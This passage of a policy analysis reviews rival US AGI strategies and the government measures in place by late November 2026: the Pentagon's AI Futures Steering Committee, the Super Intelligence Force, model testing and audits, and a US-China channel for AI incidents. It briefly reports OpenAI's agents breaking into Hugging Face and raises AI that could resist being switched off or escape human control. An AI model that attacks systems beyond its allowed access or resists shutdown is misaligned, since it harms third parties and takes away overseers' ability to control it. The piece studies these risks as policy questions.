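In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd and colleagues look for aims that could unite these camps. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful control over their lives as they come to live alongside AI systems, and if competing countries have enough stability to make that possible.

Each aim depends on the other. If governments fear an attack at any moment, they may give AI systems more authority to react faster. If they can't control those systems, they can't promise a rival that the systems will respect an agreement.

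According to Predd and colleagues, neither Washington nor Beijing wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course. This common aim is useful, but they could still disagree about how to achieve it. Washington might think it needs a large lead to protect its freedom, while Beijing might see that lead as a threat to its own. The aim becomes practical only when both sides can agree on particular dangers to avoid, such as AI that nobody controls.

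The strategies differ more in their goals than in the measures they recommend. In the RAND study *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six archetypal strategies and identify several no-regret steps that could serve as a foundation. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a strategy for competing in AI should have resilience and risk management at its core.

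All these strategies would benefit from government experts who can assess advanced AI. The government would need them to judge the progress of a moonshot program, or of a rival's program if the president were considering sabotage. Under Rideout they would help develop countermeasures, and in Egan and colleagues' plan they would test models for dangerous abilities. Better information about foreign AI programs would also be useful.

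Protecting laboratories from spies and hackers is almost as popular. SCSP supports it to preserve an American lead, and Frelinger and Mueller support it so that American AI can survive an attack. It is less clearly a no-regret measure for supporters of MAIM, because a perfectly protected laboratory could build superintelligence without fear of sabotage. They might prefer protection that keeps out criminals but not the best government hackers, though few American officials would defend that goal.

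People can also support the same measure for conflicting reasons. An intelligence center could help a president avoid attacking by mistake or choose targets for an attack. A government would have to decide how the center's information may be used before calling the center a no-regret measure.

The safest choices are probably modest: exercises that include AI companies, plans for restoring essential services, and a channel for contacting China during an AI accident. SCSP supports international cooperation on AGI security but does not specifically recommend a channel to China. One would still help its strategy, since a country that is winning also needs to avoid an accidental war.

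The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, also supports some preparation despite the uncertainty. It warns that disruption from AI could lead to badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. IFP examines whether the government should build the option to "pace" AI development, or influence its speed, without committing to a slowdown now.

That option would be harder for every camp to accept. SCSP would probably worry that any slowdown could let China catch up, and Frelinger and Mueller do not want to restrict the pace of progress. But if the United States negotiated a slowdown with China, it would need a way to make its own companies comply.

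## What governments have done with this work

By late November 2026, the US government had started on several of the measures that supporters of rival AGI strategies could accept. Congress had told senior defense officials to plan for AGI, the White House had created a task force on the dangers of AI, and the US and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of this work is at an early stage, and only the instruction to defense officials mentions AGI by name.

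| Measure | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Senior officials who plan for AGI | The law required a Pentagon committee by April 1, but no public record by June 30 showed that it existed. |
| Government tests of advanced models | The Pentagon has until June 2027 to develop a method for testing the AI it uses. The White House is considering independent checks on companies. |
| Plans for an AI emergency | The White House task force has to develop them. |
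| Incident reports from AI companies | The task force is reportedly studying whether to make them compulsory. |
| Protection of advanced AI from theft and sabotage | Congress has told the National Security Agency to write guidance. |
| A channel to China for AI incidents | Both governments have agreed to one but have not settled how it would work. |
| A promise not to attack China's AI projects | Neither government reported one after the autumn summits. |

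### The Pentagon's AGI committee

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the Pentagon's heads of research, intelligence, purchasing and budgeting.

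The committee has to write a policy for adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence." It also has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop defenses against their use of it. Its other duties concern how general-purpose AI affects military commanders and how people can override it.

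Congress has asked officials to forecast the path to AGI over several time horizons, which RAND and CNAS mostly avoided doing. It did not ask for probabilities, and the law does not define AGI, as Lawfare points out. Members who mean different things by AGI could disagree about how urgent the work is, as players did in RAND's exercises.

The duties cover RAND's five problems unevenly. Studying how AI changes military operations falls under systemic shifts, and defending against an adversary's AGI falls under wonder weapons. The rules on human override address loss of control, but only in the Pentagon's own systems. Amateurs who use AI to build weapons would be covered only if the committee treats them as adversaries. None of the duties concerns instability, or how the Chinese government might view an American AGI program.

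The membership may make that last gap worse. Congress did not reserve a seat for the undersecretary of defense for policy, whose office sent the American representative to crisis talks with the Chinese military in November. The secretary of defense can add other officials, so this would be easy to fix.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, with a public version. It expires on December 31, 2027. It could disband just as its subject becomes urgent if the AI Futures Project is right about a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or years too early if the later forecasts are right.

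In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the Pentagon had created the committee or that the committee had met. The law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been working privately. But it gets no staff or budget of its own, and even a prompt start would allow only three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who might write an acceptable report and leave the hard disagreements for later.

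### Whether RAND influenced the law

Senator Mike Rounds proposed an earlier version of the committee, called the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee," in a July 2025 bill with the same April deadline (U.S. Congress, 2025). Rounds chairs the subcommittee that had heard Mitre's testimony four months earlier. By December, the compromise bill described in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) had dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties.

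The order of events makes it plausible that Mitre's testimony helped, but doesn't show that it did. If Rounds had drawn on RAND's list, one might expect the law to mention instability, or the risk that solving one problem worsens another. The law's categories are closer to the Pentagon's usual ones, such as doctrine, training and resources. Other organizations were also trying to shape the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, and says it helped save a different AI provision during the final negotiations.

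Senator Jim Banks explained his interest in the committee in a March 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He does not mention RAND or CNAS in the letter. Banks writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of the national security community in 2025. He wants the committee to ask whether AI that speeds up AI research could give one side "an enduring AI lead," how China might sabotage American projects, and whether the United States could detect secret Chinese data centers. He also requested a briefing within 60 days.

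These are close to the questions in the think tanks' reports, and Banks shares RAND's view that the Pentagon should prepare for both fast and slow progress. But CNAS published Stokes's report five months after the letter, so the report cannot be the source of Banks's interest in secret projects. Similar language is also weak evidence of influence, because many of the think tanks' authors used to work in the Pentagon, where "avoiding surprise" is an ordinary phrase.

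Officials may also have become worried about AGI without help from think tanks. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported a September survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. The survey came out less than two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in may have influenced officials more than any think tank report.

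The evidence that governments have had contact with this work is stronger than the evidence that it has influenced them. Officials have taken part in RAND's exercises, and Canada's Privy Council Office cohosted the workshop in Ottawa. The committee's public report could provide more evidence if it cites its sources.

### A Manhattan Project and the Pentagon's strategies

In November 2024, before RAND published its five problems, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The committee that Congress created a year later can study AGI but has no money to build it.

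In his interview with RAND, Mitre said such a program made "perfect sense" for someone who cared mainly about keeping the American lead, but that it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He said a moratorium would reduce the danger of a rogue AI but could let China get ahead.

The Trump administration shares the commission's belief in a race but relies on private companies to run it. In January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that describes military AI as a race driven by commercial innovation. The strategy aims to extend the US lead in integrating AI into the armed forces, which is closer to Horowitz's emphasis on adoption than to a sprint for AGI.

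Intelligence agencies also describe the competition as one over AI in general. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the agencies called China the most capable competitor in AI in their March 2026 threat assessment and said Beijing aims to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030.

The National Defense Strategy, which Mitre had hoped senators would judge against the five problems, came out on January 23. Cameron Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that the strategy's aims are to defend the homeland, deter China, strengthen alliances and expand the defense industry. None of these is specifically about AGI. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Department of War publishes National Defense Strategy 2026* mentions AI as one of the new technologies that the strategy would use to rebuild that industry.

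Those descriptions do not show whether the strategy's writers considered AGI. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains that the public document is an unclassified summary of a longer strategy that Congress receives. The classified version could discuss AGI at length or not at all.

The January AI strategy is easier to judge by Mitre's test. It does well on systemic shifts, because the Pentagon is adopting AI quickly. In September Stanley said up to 2 million people a week were using the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 who had used AI before, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

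It does worse on artificial entities. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth telling the armed forces that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." If "alignment" has its usual meaning in AI, he is telling them to accept some risk that their systems will behave in unintended ways. That may be reasonable for software that drafts contracts, but it would be dangerous for a system that could resist being switched off.

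### Testing and emergency plans

On September 29, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'*. American officials now use the term for ordinary AI as well as for systems far more capable than humans, so its use in a new body's name is not evidence that the body is planning for AGI.

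The same day, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to test their models internally, hire outside auditors and have their boards review the results, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary and seems to have no legal force.

The accord could produce useful information, but it falls short of the government tests that Egan and colleagues at CNAS wanted, because the companies choose and pay the auditors. An official facing a crisis like the one in RAND's Two Moonshots would still depend on a company's account of its own system, or on an auditor the company hired.

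Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a reported charter that covers threats to finance, energy, transport, water and biological security. The force will also consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about hacking, security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes another of Clayton's tasks, to develop "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats."

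That is close to the contingency planning that Mitre and CNAS recommended, and Clayton's position may help him bring in intelligence on foreign AI. But it is only an assignment so far, and the force has 120 days to report to the president. If that period began on October 4, the report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the Pentagon committee's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice chair of the force and, by law, a member of the committee, so he could keep the two from duplicating work or drawing up conflicting plans.

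Scott Kupor, another vice chair, has said the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work." According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he wants officials to be able to check the results of private audits and act against companies that break existing laws. This would be a large step toward what CNAS asked for. It would also require staff who can evaluate the most advanced models, and the government has to compete with AI companies to hire them.

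A separate section of the 2026 defense act already requires the Pentagon to develop a testing method. The Pentagon must finish the method by June 2027 and assess the major AI systems it uses by January 1, 2028. The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and it excludes systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful AI might have very few users. A secret project close to AGI, for example, would probably have very few.

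Another section of the act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments, according to Lawfare. SCSP and the supporters of Rideout want better protection, but guidance does not require companies to pay for it.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5 to coordinate cases involving AI and to work with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It could help against criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI, but it would have nobody to prosecute if an AI system acted on its own and no person had broken the law.

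Some Democrats doubt that these bodies will last. Representative Lori Trahan said the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. A president can easily close a task force, while the law keeps the Pentagon's committee in place until the end of 2027.

### The incident channel with China

The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis began. On September 25, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. China's is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI".

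Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that the United States and China were still creating a direct communication channel. Each country would use it to quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

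The two governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify. A broad definition could produce so many calls that officials stop taking them seriously, while a narrow one might exclude the first signs of an accident.

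A notification system also works only if each government knows what its companies' AI is doing. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, American officials might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing during the week or so OpenAI needed to trace the attack. The system therefore depends partly on whether Clayton's force recommends mandatory incident reports and the government adopts the idea.

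Beijing would also have to believe what it heard. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the same article, supports the hotline but says it is unclear how either country would convince the other that an attack by AI agents was not deliberate. Technical records could help but might also reveal how the agents work. The planned exchanges on testing may help too, since officials who already knew each other's methods would have less to explain in an emergency.

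The United States or China could suspend an AI channel over an unrelated dispute. Beijing suspended a military channel in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts remained limited even after the two sides agreed to restore it in 2023. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that a new military working group on crisis communication first met on November 2 and 3. That group could help in a crisis involving AI, but it does not focus on AI. An AI channel might be more durable if technical staff routinely used it for small incidents and both governments agreed not to suspend it over unrelated disputes.

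When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both governments had promised another exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November, and it is unclear whether this meeting was meant to be it.

Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by China's state news agency of a broader statement by Xi that AI should remain under human control. Neither account explains what counts as a major action or how one country could check the other's compliance. An officer who approved every AI recommendation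 without reading it might comply with the wording of the agreement.

A treaty that limited AI development seems much further away. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he also thinks confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to talk. If so, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk when talks were most needed.
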